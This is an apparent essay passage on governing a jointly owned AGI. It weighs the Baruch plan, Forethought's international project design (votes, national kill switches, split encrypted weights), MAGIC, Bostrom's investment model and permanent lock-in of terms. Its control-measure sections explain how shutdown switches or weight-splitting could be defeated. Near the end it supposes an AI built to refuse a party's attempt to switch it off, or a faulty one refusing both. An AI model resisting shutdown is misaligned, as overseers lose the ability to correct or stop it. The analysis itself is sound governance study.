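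Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. He wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first, and he insisted on keeping the veto. The treaty would require states to destroy their bombs within three months of its taking effect. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The two powers never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

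The US and the Soviet Union each proposed an order of events that left the other exposed. The American plan would have let inspectors learn where Soviet facilities were while the US still had bombs. The US would have had to give up its bombs under the Soviet plan before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. An AI project would face the same problem if one party had to open its data centres before the other gave up its private models. Matched steps would help only if each step was small, as with handing over know-how.

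The dispute over the veto is harder to solve. A state that cheated could use a veto to block its own punishment, but giving up the veto would have required the Soviet Union to trust a body in which it expected the Americans to have more supporters. Two owners of a shared AI could avoid some of this problem by agreeing on penalties in advance, such as the loss of a deposit. They would then only have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

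### Plans for an international AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to a joint project to build AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. China could join later but would not be a founder, on the assumption that the US would refuse to have it as one. The plan is therefore for allies to share an AI while competing with their main rival or trying to attract it.

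The US would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves another 10 per cent for countries that follow the rules and offers the last 23 per cent for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions include setting the main terms of the specification, deploying a model, releasing its weights and changing the treaty. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the US alone or any four of the nine founders could block them.

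The requirement for two-thirds of the votes may protect the allies less than it seems to. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project excluded their shares from the total, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It could then meet the requirement alone, and the allies would have to rely on the count of founders.

The plan backs up the votes with physical controls. Half the computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the founders would also encrypt the weights and each hold a part, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. These measures are meant to stop the US from seizing the data centres once the project has created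 AGI.

Nine switches make that kind of seizure harder but raise the risk of needless stops. If each government independently had a 5 per cent chance of panicking in a given year, as in the robot example, at least one would panic in 37 per cent of years. Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one, because chips need the weights in usable form to run the model. A host country that had secretly disabled its switches could keep a model running.

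Forethought calls the proposal tentative and worries that such a project could be slow, make bad decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. More participants could also make secrets harder to protect. The plan's answer to the concentration of power is that no country should control a superintelligence alone, and that leaders who fear being shut out will insist on checks. Such checks seem plausible for the major decisions, but the US would still control everything else.

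Like those of Intelsat's first agreement, the plan's terms are interim. The members would replace them within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. America's allies in Intelsat welcomed the chance to renegotiate because they expected to be stronger by then. Forethought's Intelsat study acknowledges that American dominance in AI might grow instead, and that the US might then be less willing to give up influence. A promise to renegotiate after AGI could harm the allies if AGI had made their chips and money less necessary, so they would do better to settle the most important terms beforehand.

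Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter monopoly in 2023, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. It would put safety first and share the benefits among the members. They set aside the obvious objection that such a ban may not be politically feasible. A monopoly would also make every internal vote matter more, because a member that lost one could not legally build its own system. MAGIC could not loosen its monopoly, as Intelsat did in 1971, without reviving the race it was designed to prevent.

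Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes an arrangement closer to the present one, in which companies would develop AGI under government rules and investors around the world could buy shares in them. He considers this more practical than a new international organisation, especially if AGI arrives soon, but says he holds the view tentatively. Dissatisfied investors could sell their shares, which is simpler than leaving a treaty. But foreign shareholders would have no off switch and hold no part of the model's weights, so they would depend on the host government not to seize the company or override their votes.

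### Should the terms be permanent?

The parties might try to make the deal permanent, whereas all these arrangements assume they will want to revise it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Rivals who disagreed about values could design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give them the power to enforce it.

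Written constitutions don't cover questions their drafters never considered, but people could store an entire AI mind that understood the original agreement. When a new case arose, such as the greenhouse, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. Many copies could also decide each case separately and take a majority vote. If each of three copies independently made a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000.

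The three researchers are most confident that the information could be stored and protected from accidents. They are less sure that AIs would keep the same aims as they continued to learn, and their argument assumes that somebody will have solved alignment. They address what is feasible, not what is likely or desirable.

B has a strong reason to want permanence if it expects A to grow stronger. Suppose there is a chance q that A's fallback will rise to 20. If the terms are open to revision, B's share would then fall from 16.7 to 10. Suppose there is also a chance p that the specification contains a serious mistake that leaves B with nothing, and that the parties would quickly correct it if they could. Permanent terms are better for B when

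16.7 × p < 6.7 × q

or when p is less than two-fifths of q. If B is sure that A will grow stronger, it should accept permanent terms unless it puts the chance of a serious mistake above 40 per cent. If A has only a one in ten chance of growing stronger, even a 5 per cent chance of such a mistake is too much.

A gains nothing from permanence in this example, because she would do better under revised terms. She might still offer it to persuade B to sign. B's position is similar to that of Fearon's declining state, which would accept peace if its rival could promise not to use its future strength.

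The argument against permanence is that it also preserves mistakes. Majority voting among copies corrects random errors, but if the parties worded a clause badly, every copy will apply it. People may also change their minds about what is fair, and those born later will have had no part in the bargain. Forethought's lock-in paper warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, though it adds that some stability may be needed to prevent this.

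Making the deal permanent also conflicts with the right to stop the shared AI. To hold A to the deal after she has become powerful, the AI must be able to refuse her, including when she tries to switch it off. A faulty AI with the same ability could refuse both parties. They could design it to obey only joint orders, but they would once again need two keys to stop it in an emergency.

Forethought suggests making an institution stable against everything except certain approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A and B could permanently guarantee each party a minimum and leave the rest open to revision. If B's minimum were 14, a stronger A could push B down from 16.7 to 14 but not to 10, and the parties could still correct mistakes that did not affect the guarantee.

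The parties might also leave the terms easy to change for the first few years, when they are most likely to discover mistakes, and then make them harder to change in stages. If A grew stronger in the meantime, she would have a reason to put off each stage. The original agreement should therefore make the stages automatic, so that A would need B's consent to delay them.
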